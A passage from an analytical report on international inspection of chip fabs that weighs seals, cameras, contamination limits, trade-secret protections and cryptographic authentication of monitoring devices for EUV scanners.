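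ASML could make diversion harder by sending a replacement only after the host had shipped the old module, or by requiring the host to return the old module within a few weeks. Its 90 percent reuse rate covers only parts that came back, so it can't be used to estimate how many modules go missing. ASML could also compare failure rates among fabs. If most fabs replaced a wafer stage once in several years and one replaced three in a year, inspectors could ask to see the old stages. A host that bought its scanners from a domestic maker would face no such outside check unless the agreement also gave inspectors access to the maker's factory and repair records.

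## Can seals and cameras be used in a cleanroom without harming production?

An inspectorate would most want to seal a scanner's projection optics, which are also among the easiest parts to damage. If replacing contaminated optics idled a scanner for two weeks, the downtime would cost its owner about €24 million at the €72,000 an hour that Neefs and colleagues cite. That is more than the price of 20 electronic seals for every EUV scanner in service. Fabs therefore have good reason to keep out devices that shed dust or give off vapor. A host could give the same reason to obstruct inspectors, so the two sides would need to agree on limits and tests before any device arrived.

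### Cleanroom classes

Fabs grade their air on a scale from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It runs from class 1, the cleanest, to class 9, which is roughly ordinary indoor air. The standard, ISO's *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2015), sets the classes by counting airborne particles. The most that a cubic meter of air may contain is

C = 10^N × (0.1 ÷ D)^2.08

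where N is the class and D is a particle size in micrometers. C includes every particle of that size or larger. For class 5 and a size of 0.5 micrometers, the limit is

C = 10^5 × (0.1 ÷ 0.5)^2.08 ≈ 3,520 particles.

Each step up the scale allows ten times as many particles, so the limit for class 6 is 35,200. Large particles have much lower limits. According to a table from Engineering ToolBox, class 6 air may contain only 293 particles of 5 micrometers or more.

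The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry planning document, recommends class 6 for the fab as a whole. The room doesn't need to be cleaner because fabs now keep critical areas in small enclosures with their own cleaner air (IRDS 2023). The air in enclosures that hold bare wafers is usually between class 1 and class 3. In an EUV scanner, the light travels through a vacuum, where a count of particles per cubic meter of air means little.

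The sub-fab is usually less clean than the room above, perhaps class 7 or 8, but the two do not always have separate air. Arizona State University's *Semiconductor Cleanroom Design Guidelines* (2023) describes a common layout in which clean air flows down through the cleanroom floor into the sub-fab. If the fab recirculates that air, particle filters would stop dust from a device in the sub-fab, but its vapors could reach the cleanroom.

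### Particles from a cut wire

An inspector removes the IAEA's metal cap seal by cutting a stranded wire. If the cut broke off a sliver of copper with the volume of a 0.1-millimeter cube, and all of it turned into spheres one micrometer across, there would be about 1.9 million of them. That is enough to bring 230 cubic meters of particle-free air up to the class 6 limit. A real cut would mostly produce larger pieces that fall quickly, and the room's airflow would soon carry the rest away.

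The greater danger is that a piece of wire falls into an open machine. Copper is especially harmful because its atoms can spread through silicon and spoil transistors. Inspectors could avoid most of the risk by cutting the wire while the panel is shut, with the cutter inside a small bag or under a vacuum nozzle, and wiping the area before anyone opens the machine. A plastic sheath would help hold the wire's strands together, provided the plastic did not give off harmful vapors.

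### Vapors that settle on optics

Vapors are harder to deal with because a seal can release them for months without anyone noticing. IRDS (2024) describes how ammonia in cleanroom air disrupted the chemistry of new photoresists in the 1990s and distorted the printed lines. Later, the 193-nanometer light in DUV scanners made sulfur dioxide react and form tiny crystals on masks and lenses.

The most concerning vapors from seals are heavy hydrocarbons, which some adhesives and plastics give off, and siloxanes, which come from silicone rubbers, greases and glues. Both stick to optical surfaces, where the scanner's light can turn them into a permanent deposit. Engineers then have to thoroughly clean or replace the lens and realign the optics. A chemical that fabs use to help photoresist stick to wafers is already a strong source of siloxanes, so fabs have filters and experience with them, but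 can tolerate less from another source.

Scanner makers typically set the vapor limits for the surrounding air, often at a few parts per billion. Whether a device would exceed them depends on how much clean air dilutes its vapor:

concentration = emission rate ÷ flow of clean air

Suppose a camera with a silicone gasket gives off 100 micrograms of siloxane an hour. In a scanner bay that receives 10,000 cubic meters of clean air an hour, the concentration would be 0.01 micrograms per cubic meter, or less than a thousandth of a part per billion for a typical siloxane, which could be harmless. In a cabinet that receives only 10 cubic meters an hour, it would be about two-thirds of a part per billion. That one camera would use up a large share of the limit, which could make its gasket unacceptable there.

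According to IRDS, most effects of airborne chemicals depend on the dose, which is the concentration multiplied by the exposure time. A seal that stays in place for a year therefore needs much stricter limits than a tool an inspector uses for ten minutes. The simplest remedies are to ban silicone, replace adhesives with metal clamps or screws, and bake the parts beforehand to drive off vapors.

### Light, heat and vibration

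Photoresist reacts to ultraviolet and blue light, so lithography areas have yellow or amber lamps. Wafers spend most of their time in closed containers and machines, so a stray flash in the aisle would rarely reach one. A fab would still object to a camera with a white lamp or a blue status light, but both are easy to remove or cover.

Amber light could cause more trouble for the inspectors. They check the IAEA's new passive seal by comparing photographs taken months apart, which might not match if the first were taken in white light and the next in amber. The seal reader's lamp would therefore need an amber filter from the start. Amber light would be a bigger problem for Sandia's prototype with the color-changing chemical. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a swirl of differently colored beads identifies each of these seals, and many colors look alike under amber light.

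Heat from a camera should rarely be a problem outside the machine. A small camera might give off 10 watts, while an engineer standing beside the scanner gives off about 100. Inside the machine's housing, or next to an air intake, even 10 watts could disturb equipment that depends on a very steady temperature.

For vibration, IRDS recommends that floors in lithography areas meet a criterion called VC-D, which allows 6.25 micrometers per second. (The roadmap prints the unit as millimeters, evidently by mistake.) Whether a camera's cooling fan would matter depends on what it is attached to. Take a fan with a 30-gram rotor that is 10 micrometers off balance and turns 3,000 times a minute. If someone bolted it to a loose 10-kilogram panel, the panel would move at up to

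0.03 kg × 10 µm × 314 per second ÷ 10 kg ≈ 9 µm per second.

This is above the floor limit. If the same force acted on the scanner's full 180 tons, it would move the scanner at only about 0.0005 micrometers per second. A camera on the wall would be safer still, and inspectors would see more from there. The fan also stirs up dust and has grease in its bearings, and these problems are harder to avoid.

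### Radio signals, batteries and static

Radio signals and other electromagnetic interference can make fab equipment freeze or give false readings. IRDS lists wireless communication among the sources and says fabs often misdiagnose the problem. SEMI's E176 guide recommends limits on interference and ways to reduce it. R&D World, a trade publication, favors shielding the sensitive room or machine, but an inspectorate could more easily use cables. The wireless version of the IAEA's new electronic seal would therefore be a poor choice beside a scanner. Interference could also disturb the seal and cause a false alarm.

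The EOSS runs on lithium AA batteries, and one common type contains thionyl chloride, which forms sulfur dioxide and hydrogen chloride if it leaks into moist air. Sulfur dioxide is the gas that left crystals on DUV lenses. An inspectorate should choose another type of battery or put the batteries in a separate sealed case. It could also run the EOSS on the fab's power supply and keep a battery only for backup, which would mean fewer battery changes in the cleanroom.

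Static electricity attracts dust and damages masks. For the chrome masks that DUV scanners use, IRDS recommends no exposure to electric fields, because even weak fields can shift the pattern and the damage adds up. Plastic seals can hold a charge, and peeling off an adhesive seal creates one. Grounded metal and plastics that let charge drain away reduce the risk of a spark, but they may not protect a mask from weaker fields. IRDS recommends metal shielding around masks and refers fabs to another SEMI standard, E163. The inspectorate should also keep its plastic parts and tape away from where masks enter and leave the scanner.

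### The tests a device would have to pass

Fabs already have many electronic devices in and around their cleanrooms, including security cameras, particle counters, alignment sensors inside scanners, and vibration sensors that help predict pump failures. A new seal or camera would need to go through much the same approval as any other equipment.

ISO has a test for particles and another for vapors. The particle test is in Part 14 of the cleanroom series, and ISO's 2014 draft sets out the steps:

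1. The supplier and the customer agree on the particle sizes and the modes of operation to test.
2. Testers unpack the device and look for damage, dirt, surface films and misplaced lubricant.
3. They find the places where the device sheds the most particles.
4. They measure the particles there in each mode, ideally in three size ranges, and compare the results with the class limits.
5. They inspect the device again and record which class it suits.

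A seal sheds almost no particles while it hangs on a panel, so a particle test should include attaching it, opening it and cutting its wire.

Testers follow Part 15 for vapors, which ISO updated in May 2026. The contents of ISO's *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2026) indicate that they measure what the device gives off, calculate an emission rate, and work out the effect on a particular cleanroom. That effect depends on the room's airflow, so a seal that passed in one fab might need a new calculation for another, though not necessarily a new measurement.

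A device could pass both tests and still be unsuitable. ISO's 2026 edition of Part 14 excludes the electrostatic and thermal properties of materials, and neither test is designed to measure stray light, vibration or radio interference. The fab would have to check these separately. ASML would also need to approve anything attached to its scanners, since it sets many of the limits and might otherwise refuse responsibility for later damage.

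After the laboratory tests, the inspectorate could try the device in the sub-fab for a few months, and then on one scanner, while the fab monitored defects and air quality. Instruments can now measure vapors in real time at concentrations from parts per billion down to parts per trillion. If a host later blamed a seal for contamination, readings from before and after installation would be useful evidence, although inspectors would need some assurance that the host had not altered them.

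Once a model had passed, staff would still have to clean each unit before taking it into the cleanroom, usually by wiping it with alcohol. The inspectorate should check that wiping doesn't blur a seal's identifying pattern. Some solvents also crack polycarbonate, and inspectors could mistake the cracks for tampering.

### Which devices could be used where

| Device | In the sub-fab or storage | Beside the scanner or on its covers |
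|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal with a wire | As built | As built, if inspectors catch the debris when they cut the wire |
| Aluminum and polycarbonate seal | As built | Probably as built, with an amber light on the reader |
| Fiber-optic electronic seal | Probably as built | With a cable connection and safer or more distant batteries |
| Fan-cooled camera | Probably as built | Not as built; it needs a sealed housing without a fan |

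These judgments are based on the devices' materials and the published limits, not on test results. The aluminum and polycarbonate seal looks best for panels that engineers seldom open, because it has no power source and inspectors can check it on the spot. Inspectors would still have to capture any debris when they removed the seal.

With an electronic seal, the inspectorate could leave the electronics and batteries in the sub-fab and run only the glass fiber up to the scanner. Engineers would then need a connector near the door so they could open the loop without going downstairs. The inspectorate would have to test whether the connector made it easier to slip in a substitute fiber between two pulses of light.

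The camera could also go behind a sealed window, in a service passage next to the tools. Arizona State University recommends putting lithography tools in a clean bay beside such a passage, called a chase, through which the used air returns. Technicians could service a camera in the chase without entering the bay. Getting a clear view of the right doors through the window might be difficult in a crowded fab.

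### Seals inside the machine

None of the four devices, as built, should go inside the scanner's covers. This is a problem for the projection optics, because their joints with the frame are inside the machine. In an EUV scanner, the optics are also in a vacuum, where no airflow dilutes vapors before they reach the mirrors. Approval for one part of the vacuum system might not apply to another. Donders, who was involved in ASML's early work on vacuum requirements, said in Semiconductor Digest's *EUV* that conditions in the light source are very different from those in the scanner.

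Tags have the same problem. The adhesive in Sandia's reflective tag would make it a poor choice for a collector or any other part inside the vacuum. Measuring the texture of the part's metal mounting seems better there, despite the risk of forgery.

On installed scanners, the inspectorate could seal the outer covers that engineers must remove to reach the optics. This would keep the seals out of the vacuum, but engineers would have to break them more often if the same covers also led to other parts. ASML would have to identify any covers that lead only to the optics. On new scanners, ASML could fit an all-metal seal to the optics at the factory, before the final cleaning, and test it with the rest of the machine.

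## What could cameras record without exposing trade secrets?

Even if a camera is clean enough for a fab, the fab's owner may reject it because its pictures could expose trade secrets. The inspectorate needs to know when someone opened a cover and whether a large module went in or out, but an ordinary security camera beside a scanner would record much more than that.

The operator's screen may show exposure and focus settings that the fab spent months tuning. Labels on wafer containers and mask cases could identify customers' products. Wider views would show which companies' machines the fab uses and how it arranges them. Pictures of a repair would reveal some of ASML's methods, such as the order in which its engineers remove parts.

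Wafer movements reveal production volume. A standard container holds 25 wafers, so 190 containers entering a scanner in a day would mean about 4,750 exposures. If a fab had ten EUV scanners running at that rate and finished 2,500 wafers a day, each wafer would pass through an EUV scanner 47,500 ÷ 2,500 = 19 times. A competitor would want that number because it is part of the chip's recipe. An agreement that tracked new AI chips would require the host to declare much of its output anyway, but the host could still object to pictures that showed a rival such details.

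### How closely chipmakers guard their fabs

Visitors to a shareholders' meeting at the Icheon site of SK Hynix, the Korean memory-chip maker, had to put stickers over the front and back cameras of their phones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Sites with Strict Security... US Subsidy Conditions Are 'Unreasonable'*. Company officials said the rules also applied to employees, and that guards immediately called out anyone who removed a sticker.

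The Albany NanoTech Complex, a research site in New York State, allows cameras under strict conditions. The *Camera Use Permit* form from NY Creates, which runs the complex, requires approval from both the site and the owner of the area or tool. Applicants who want to use a camera in a cleanroom must name the tools and their location, and a permit lasts at most 12 months. NY Creates' access policy (2025) also requires foreign visitors to have a clearance, which their hosts must request at least ten business days ahead. The clearance lasts a year, so inspectors who already had one could still arrive at short notice.

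Commercial companies also control what outsiders can learn. GlobalFoundries' *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026) requires a non-disclosure agreement before most suppliers' staff enter its facilities, and the company shares a customer's data only with that customer's permission. Under ASML's *Information for visitors*, a host accompanies guests at all times, and guests need permission to take pictures for external use. Intel's *Unescorted Access Request for Contingent Workers & Privileged Visitors* (2023) lets the company revoke access at any time without notice. An inspectorate could not work under that condition, so an agreement would have to give it a right of access that the company could not revoke.

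ASML's *Media library* shows the inside of its assembly cleanrooms, and TSMC's photo gallery has pictures of fab interiors for anyone who accepts the license terms. But the companies chose those pictures and could leave out anything sensitive, whereas an inspection camera records whatever is in front of it.

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to ten years in prison for photographing and copying the company's secrets. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026) reports that Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, improve its bids to supply TSMC. Some of the secrets concerned etching equipment for two-nanometer chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). An early report, TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak*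 (2025), described more than 700 photographs of technical material.

The case shows that legible technical documents are worth stealing, but it is weaker evidence that blurred images of a closed machine are. It could still affect an inspectorate. Because the court applied Taiwan's National Security Act, Taiwan might have to change its law before TSMC could let detailed pictures of such equipment leave the country.

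### Limiting what the camera records

The host and the inspectorate could restrict a camera in several ways, each of which sacrifices some evidence.

| Restriction | What it protects | What the inspectorate loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed view of covers and exits | Screens and the rest of the bay | Anything outside the frame |
| Low resolution | Text, labels and fine repair work | Small parts, tag patterns and damage to seals |
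| Masked areas | The wafer entrance and nearby machines | Anything behind the mask |
| Still pictures at intervals | Many of the steps in a repair | Short events |
| Recording only when a seal opens | Normal production | Removals that bypass the seal |
| Encrypted storage in the fab | Pictures that might leak abroad | All the pictures, if the host withholds them |
| Automated review that releases only exceptions | Ordinary pictures | Anything the software overlooks |

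Of the ways to hide trade secrets, low resolution probably deprives the inspectorate of the least useful information. Suppose a picture is 400 pixels wide and covers four meters of the scanner and the aisle, so that each pixel covers one centimeter. A letter five millimeters high on a screen would be half a pixel tall and unreadable, while a 65-centimeter collector mirror would span 65 pixels. The host could check a camera with a coarse sensor more easily than one that blurred sharp pictures in software.

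Wafer containers, about 40 centimeters wide, would still be visible at that resolution, so the host would want a mask over the wafer entrance. The mask should hide an area narrower than the smallest module that inspectors want to follow. Its position matters too, because a mask that blocks 40 centimeters at a distance of four meters blocks 80 centimeters at eight meters, enough to hide a collector. Fitting a hood to a screen, or turning it away from the camera, avoids this problem.

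Recording only when a seal opens would greatly reduce the number of pictures. If engineers open a scanner 15 to 45 times a year for four and a half hours each time, a picture every five minutes would produce about 800 to 2,400 a year, compared with about 105,000 from a camera that never stopped. However, nearly all the remaining pictures would show repairs, which ASML might want to keep private. And if the host defeated the seal without triggering the camera, the inspectorate would lose both records. Taking a few extra pictures at random times would make defeating the seal riskier for the host.

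If the pictures were encrypted and stored in the fab, inspectors could review them there and take away only their findings. But the host could withhold the pictures, as Iran did. Requiring a key from each side to decrypt them would stop the host from viewing them alone, but the host could still refuse to provide its key. A better compromise might be to send coarse pictures of the exits abroad every day and keep closer views of the scanner in the fab.

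Software could also review the pictures inside the fab and release only those that show something unexpected, such as a large object leaving when the host had not announced a repair. The inspectorate would then depend on the kind of machine-learning software that the IAEA approves one facility at a time. Inspectors could check for missed events by examining a random sample of the other pictures on site.

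### How often to take a picture

Suppose a camera takes a picture every Δ minutes, and an event stays in view for T minutes. If the event starts at a random point between pictures, the chance that at least one picture shows it is

P = min(1, T ÷ Δ).

A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes has a 20 percent chance (2 ÷ 10) of catching a two-minute act. It is certain to catch a four-hour module removal done in view, which would appear in about 24 pictures. Only the time in view counts, so if the camera covers only the exit and the crate passes in two minutes, the chance is again 20 percent. If a host repeated a two-minute act ten times at unrelated moments, the camera would have an 89 percent chance of catching it at least once.

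The formula fails if the host can predict when the camera will take pictures. With a strict ten-minute schedule, a host that detected one picture, perhaps from the camera's network traffic, could do a two-minute job right after the next one with no risk of being photographed. The inspectorate could instead make the waits random, averaging ten minutes, so that the host can't use the time of one picture to predict the next. The chance of catching an act is then 1 − e^(−T/Δ), which is 18 percent for two minutes and practically 100 percent for four hours, so random timing lowers the chance very little in either case.

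Taking pictures less often does not hide production volume well. If 190 containers a day were each in view for 30 seconds, a picture every ten minutes would show about 5 percent of them, or 285 in a month. Someone who obtained the pictures could estimate the month's volume from that count with a typical error of about 6 percent. The wafer entrance would therefore need a mask even if the camera took few pictures.

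### How chemical and nuclear inspectors handle secrets

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to inspect commercial plants. Its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2019) acknowledges that the inspections are intrusive and that states have legitimate concerns about disclosure.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the main protections. A state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job, and must not record unrelated information. Photographs needed only for inspecting one plant may stay there under lock and key. Inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The annex also calls for agreements for individual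 plants to include detailed arrangements for continuous monitoring equipment, which stays in the plant after inspectors leave.

Under the convention's rules for managed access, a host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. A host that prevents inspectors from seeing something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation. These rules also apply to routine inspections of some ordinary chemical plants, according to the text of the convention on Acts Online. Inspectors may request photographs, but the host's representatives take them. The United States uses similar methods for some IAEA visits, and its regulations on eCFR give removing papers and covering displays as examples.

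A fab could adopt most of these rules, but covering things is harder with a permanent camera. A chemical plant can cover a screen for a few days, but fab operators need their screens all year, so the camera's view would have to exclude the screens from the start.

Chipmakers might also object to the OPCW's rules on leaks. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the director-general can discipline them or, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A company that lost a valuable process secret would want compensation, so an agreement on chips might need a fund to pay it.

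Uranium enrichment plants have to protect the design of their centrifuges from competitors and from countries that might use it to make weapons. In 1983 six countries, the IAEA and Euratom, which inspects nuclear material in Europe, finished work on an arrangement called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls. Several times a year they can ask to enter without warning, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. They follow an agreed route and look for changes to the pipes between centrifuges that might allow the plant to enrich uranium beyond the declared level.

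A two-hour delay is long enough to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild the piping. In a fab, the same delay would let the host blank its screens, put away labeled containers and change the mask in a scanner, but not reinstall missing projection optics. Such visits could therefore help verify the equipment, but not which chips it had been printing.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose inspecting fabs and suggest that inspectors could use a site's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. This would not require pictures of wafers. They also suggest limiting inspectors' access to protect trade secrets, though their example is a check on AI training rather than on a fab.

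Confidentiality rules have not always satisfied industry. The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections, and between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added visits to relevant sites. The draft required inspectors to be as unintrusive as possible, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The American drug industry still opposed routine visits, fearing that visitors would learn about its production methods or obtain valuable microbes. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put confidential business information at risk while doing little to expose violators.

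The drug industry's objection applies less strongly to cameras that record only closed covers, because nobody can make a chip from a picture of a scanner the way a stolen microbe can be grown into more of the same product. But a fab owner could still make both American arguments, that inspections would reveal too much about honest companies and too little about cheats.

### Are restricted cameras worth installing?

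The host has a reasonable case for refusing cameras. A visiting inspector forgets most details, but an archive of pictures preserves them for years, and a thief could copy the whole archive at once. Better software might later extract information that nobody can see in the pictures today. The secrets also belong to several companies, so ASML and the fab's customers might each want a veto. Seals and tags would reveal much less about production than cameras would.

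The inspectorate could reply that heavy masking makes a camera useless. Suppose the camera has a 20 percent chance of taking a picture during a two-minute act, masks hide half the places where the act could happen, and reviewers notice 90 percent of what the pictures show. The chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 percent. A host that knew where the masks were could act in the masked areas and reduce that chance to zero. The camera would then add almost nothing to an electronic seal's record.

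The inspectorate's argument is convincing for small parts and quick adjustments, but much less so for large modules. A camera that captures little detail can show a four-hour module removal without making the screen readable or recording the wafer entrance. The inspectorate should accept masks over the screen and wafer entrance, but not over a sealed door or the route out. If the host insisted on masking the door or route, the camera money would be better spent on sending inspectors to repairs. Stored scanners process no wafers, so cameras in storage rooms would need far fewer restrictions.

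The two sides could settle some of the argument with a trial. The host's engineers would carry a dummy module past the camera at times of their choosing, and the inspectorate's reviewers would try to spot it. Specialists from the chipmaker and ASML would try to work out production volumes, settings and repair methods from the same pictures. If the reviewers missed the module or the specialists uncovered a secret, the two sides could adjust the camera's view and repeat the trial before the camera went into service.

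## How could inspectors trust devices left in a fab the host controls?

A trial with a dummy module can show that a camera works on the day of the trial. The inspectors then leave the camera under the host's control for months. The inspectorate has to draw conclusions from a device it cannot see, and the host has to accept a device in its cleanroom that it is not allowed to open.

Each side has its own process for checking such a device. The host uses certification to establish that the device is safe and collects only what the two sides agreed. Certification includes the contamination tests and the limits on a camera's view. The inspectorate uses authentication to establish that the device is genuine and its data complete and unaltered. Brotz explains in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that both processes aim to confirm that the device performs every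 agreed function and no others. The host might look for a hidden microphone, and the inspectorate for a hidden switch that makes the camera repeat an old picture.

### Why each side wants the last look

The inspectorate's check and the host's check would each be fairly easy on its own, but they conflict because anyone who can examine a device in private can also alter it. Suppose the inspectorate checks a camera in its laboratory and ships it to the fab. The host's engineers want to take it apart before it enters the cleanroom, but once they have had it in their workshop for a week, the inspectorate no longer knows what is inside. If the inspectorate takes the camera back for another check, the host has the same problem. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both sides will typically want to be the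 last to have access.

Buying a commercial camera does not avoid the conflict. Brotz treats a device as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it, so a camera that the host bought and kept until the inspectors arrived counts as host-supplied.

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the opponent that IAEA equipment has to withstand. This opponent knows everything about the device except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practice on, may know of unpublished software flaws, and can make exact counterfeits of a damaged housing. A host with an advanced fab would fit this description unusually well, since it could also make altered copies of the camera's chips.

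Past agreements offer some reassurance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement. But Tolk and Zendel point out that inspectors without adequate authentication cannot know whether anyone has tampered with their equipment. Inspectors would also see a clean record if someone had cheated without being detected.

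### Who should supply the devices?

The IAEA usually designs, builds and authenticates its own equipment, then gives the host a chance to certify it. Seals suit this approach because they are small and the host can easily see what they do. A host may be less willing to accept a camera, since it could contain parts that collect far more than pictures.

The host supplied some of the equipment for measuring nuclear warheads, because the measurements could reveal how the weapon was built. MacArthur and colleagues say that inspectors often get very little opportunity to authenticate such devices. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser warns that a host that also controls the surroundings can build "a machine that always gives you a green light."

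MacArthur and colleagues favor joint development, in which the two sides agree on the design, share as much of the construction and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. Neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand. This would take longer than buying cameras, but it would deal with many objections before hundreds of devices had been made. A chip agreement between the United States and China would also give both sides a reason to be fair, because each would have its own devices in the other's fabs.

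An inspectorate could also use equipment the fab already has. The IAEA calls this joint use, and Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, cite the agency's experience with it at Rokkasho, a nuclear reprocessing plant in Japan. Sharing can save money and give inspectors data they could not get with independent equipment. However, the IAEA sets strict conditions. The equipment must stay under seal, the operator may not touch it without an IAEA inspector present, and only the IAEA may install software updates. Besides its general equipment tests, the IAEA also requires a vulnerability analysis of the equipment as the partners will use it.

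A chipmaker would find these conditions hard to accept for a scanner, which its engineers have to reach at any hour. Sandia developed a device, the Enhanced Data Authentication System, that might avoid this problem. It branches off the cable from an operator's instrument, as close to the sensor as possible, and gives inspectors an authenticated copy of every byte without interfering with the plant. Sandia tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear site.

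On an EUV scanner, such a branch could copy the count of laser pulses. The full count would reveal how much the fab was producing, so the device might report only whether the count had passed an agreed limit. MacArthur and colleagues describe this kind of threshold reporting for secret warhead measurements. A limit near zero could confirm that a scanner was idle, though the inspectorate would still need to know that the cable led to the right laser.

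Tolk and Zendel advise inspectors to withhold their measurements until the operator has made its declaration, because the operator could otherwise adjust the declaration to fit. A fab should likewise hand over its maintenance log before it sees the seal's record of openings. Tolk and Zendel also warn that when one device triggers another, the signal between them has to be disguised, or the host could learn what sets off the second device. In the collector exchange described earlier, the seal could disguise its real signals to the camera by also sending dummy signals at random times.

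### One picture from camera to reviewer

Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates trust in the equipment from trust in its data. Inspectors need to know that the data came from the specified device, that the device collected them in the right period, and that nobody changed them afterwards. A camera could use standard cryptography for this. Suppose it takes a picture at 6:10 on a Thursday morning:

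1. The sensor turns the light into numbers, and a processor in the same housing makes them into an image file.
2. The processor adds the camera's identity, the time and a sequence number, say 48,211.
3. It puts the whole file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find another file with the same one.
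4. It signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one.
5. It stores the file and signature in the housing and sends a copy to the inspectorate.
6. The reviewer's computer calculates the hash again, checks the signature, and confirms that the time is plausible and that the picture follows number 48,210.

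The camera has to sign its pictures inside its housing. If it sent unsigned pictures to a recorder in the next room, the host could replace them on the way, and the recorder would sign the replacements. The IAEA already uses public-key cryptography in a system that collects data from field instruments, and Finch and colleagues list the agency's current cameras as compatible.

Numbering the pictures in sequence lets a reviewer spot missing ones. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces 288 a day, so Thursday's might be numbered 48,137 to 48,424. If numbers 48,300 to 48,305 never arrive, half an hour is missing. The reviewer cannot tell from the numbers whether the host deleted those pictures or the network lost them, but can ask for the copies stored in the camera housing.

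The camera's clock might be wrong, particularly if it gets the time from the host's network. The inspectorate can check it by sending the camera an unpredictable number to include in its next signed file. If the inspectorate sends the number at 6:08 and receives the file at 6:12, the camera must have signed the file between those times.

Public-key signatures also protect the host. In a simpler method, the camera and the reviewer share one secret key, so the inspectorate could forge a picture and accuse the host of a violation. The host or a third government can use a public key to check that a picture is genuine, as long as the inspectorate has no copy of the private key.

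The camera would have to encrypt its pictures as well as sign them to keep the host or a spy from reading them. Tolk and Zendel treat anything that leaves the housing unencrypted as shared with the host. But the host will want to know what the camera is sending abroad. The inspectorate could give the host the decryption key for each month's pictures a month later, so the host could confirm that the camera had recorded only what the two sides agreed.

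If the pictures have to stay in the fab, the camera can still send out their hashes. At 32 bytes each, a day's 288 hashes total about nine kilobytes and reveal nothing useful about production. When inspectors later see the pictures, they can use the hashes to confirm that the pictures are the originals. The host could still withhold the pictures, as Iran did.

### A genuine picture of a false scene

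| What the host does | What the reviewer can find in the data |
|---|---|
| Changes a signed picture | The signature does not match |
| Deletes pictures | Gaps in the sequence numbers |
| Sends last week's pictures again | Old numbers and times |
| Changes pictures before the camera signs them | Nothing |
| Uses a stolen private key | Probably nothing |
| Puts a false scene in front of the lens | Nothing |

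A signature proves only that a particular key signed a particular file. If the host put a screen in front of the lens, or moved the camera to a room with a mock scanner, a camera with its internals intact would still sign the pictures and every check would succeed. Restrictions that protect trade secrets make this deception easier, because a picture only 400 pixels wide would hide many of the screen's flaws that a sharp camera could capture at close range.

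Sealing the camera's bracket to the wall would make the camera harder to move. The inspectorate could also place an amber lamp beside the scanner, make it flash unpredictably, and check that the flashes appear in the pictures. A host with fast enough software might add the flashes to a false scene, so inspectors should still compare the camera's view with the room when they visit. A second camera at another angle would force the host to fake two consistent views.

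Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, tested a method that uses radio waves instead of pictures. They put empty steel drums in a metal storage container measuring 6 by 2.2 by 2.1 meters. Two antennas sent and received radio waves, which bounced off the walls, the drums and 20 small aluminum mirrors on motors. Each mirror could turn to 200 positions, and each combination of positions changed how the waves traveled. The signal's strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz formed a kind of fingerprint.

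The inspector needs to visit only once, to set up the equipment. Once the room is sealed, the inspector secretly records the fingerprints for a random list of mirror positions. After the visit, the inspector sends the host positions from the list, and the host has to set the mirrors and return the fingerprint within a short time. If the returned fingerprint is close enough to the recorded one, the room has not changed. The inspector uses each entry only once and mixes in other random positions, so that the host cannot tell which answers the inspector can check.

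Moving one drum by about a millimeter changed the fingerprint more than it normally varied over four weeks. Moving the drum 7.5 millimeters had as much effect as removing it. Each measurement took 0.4 seconds, so an inspector could record 8,760 fingerprints, enough for one check an hour for a year, in just under an hour.

Tobisch and colleagues also looked at ways a host might fake the answers. A full physical simulation of the container would have been about a thousand times larger than the biggest ones then possible. Neural networks trained on about a million measurements could not predict the fingerprints well enough when 16 or more mirrors were moving. But the researchers estimated that 11 million measurements, which a host could collect in about eight weeks, would be enough to defeat the 20-mirror version. A store that had to stay shut for years would need more mirrors, and the inspectorate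 would have to repeat the tests with current machine learning.

The method doesn't need a secure connection or tamper-resistant sensors in the room, and it produces no pictures that could reveal a secret. Like the IAEA's laser curtain, it would be useless around a working scanner but could work in a locked room of stored scanners or spare projection optics. Such a room might measure 20 by 12 by 6 meters, about 50 times the volume of the container. Nobody has shown that the method would detect one missing module in a room that large.

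### Enclosures, keys and repairs

Inspectors can trust a camera's signatures only as far as its private key is protected, so the inspectorate would put the camera in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that leaves visible or recorded evidence if someone gets inside. Tolk and Zendel say the enclosure should also cover the sensors and data cables, and that designers should minimize the surface that inspectors have to check. A state could copy the housing exactly, so each one also needs its own tag.

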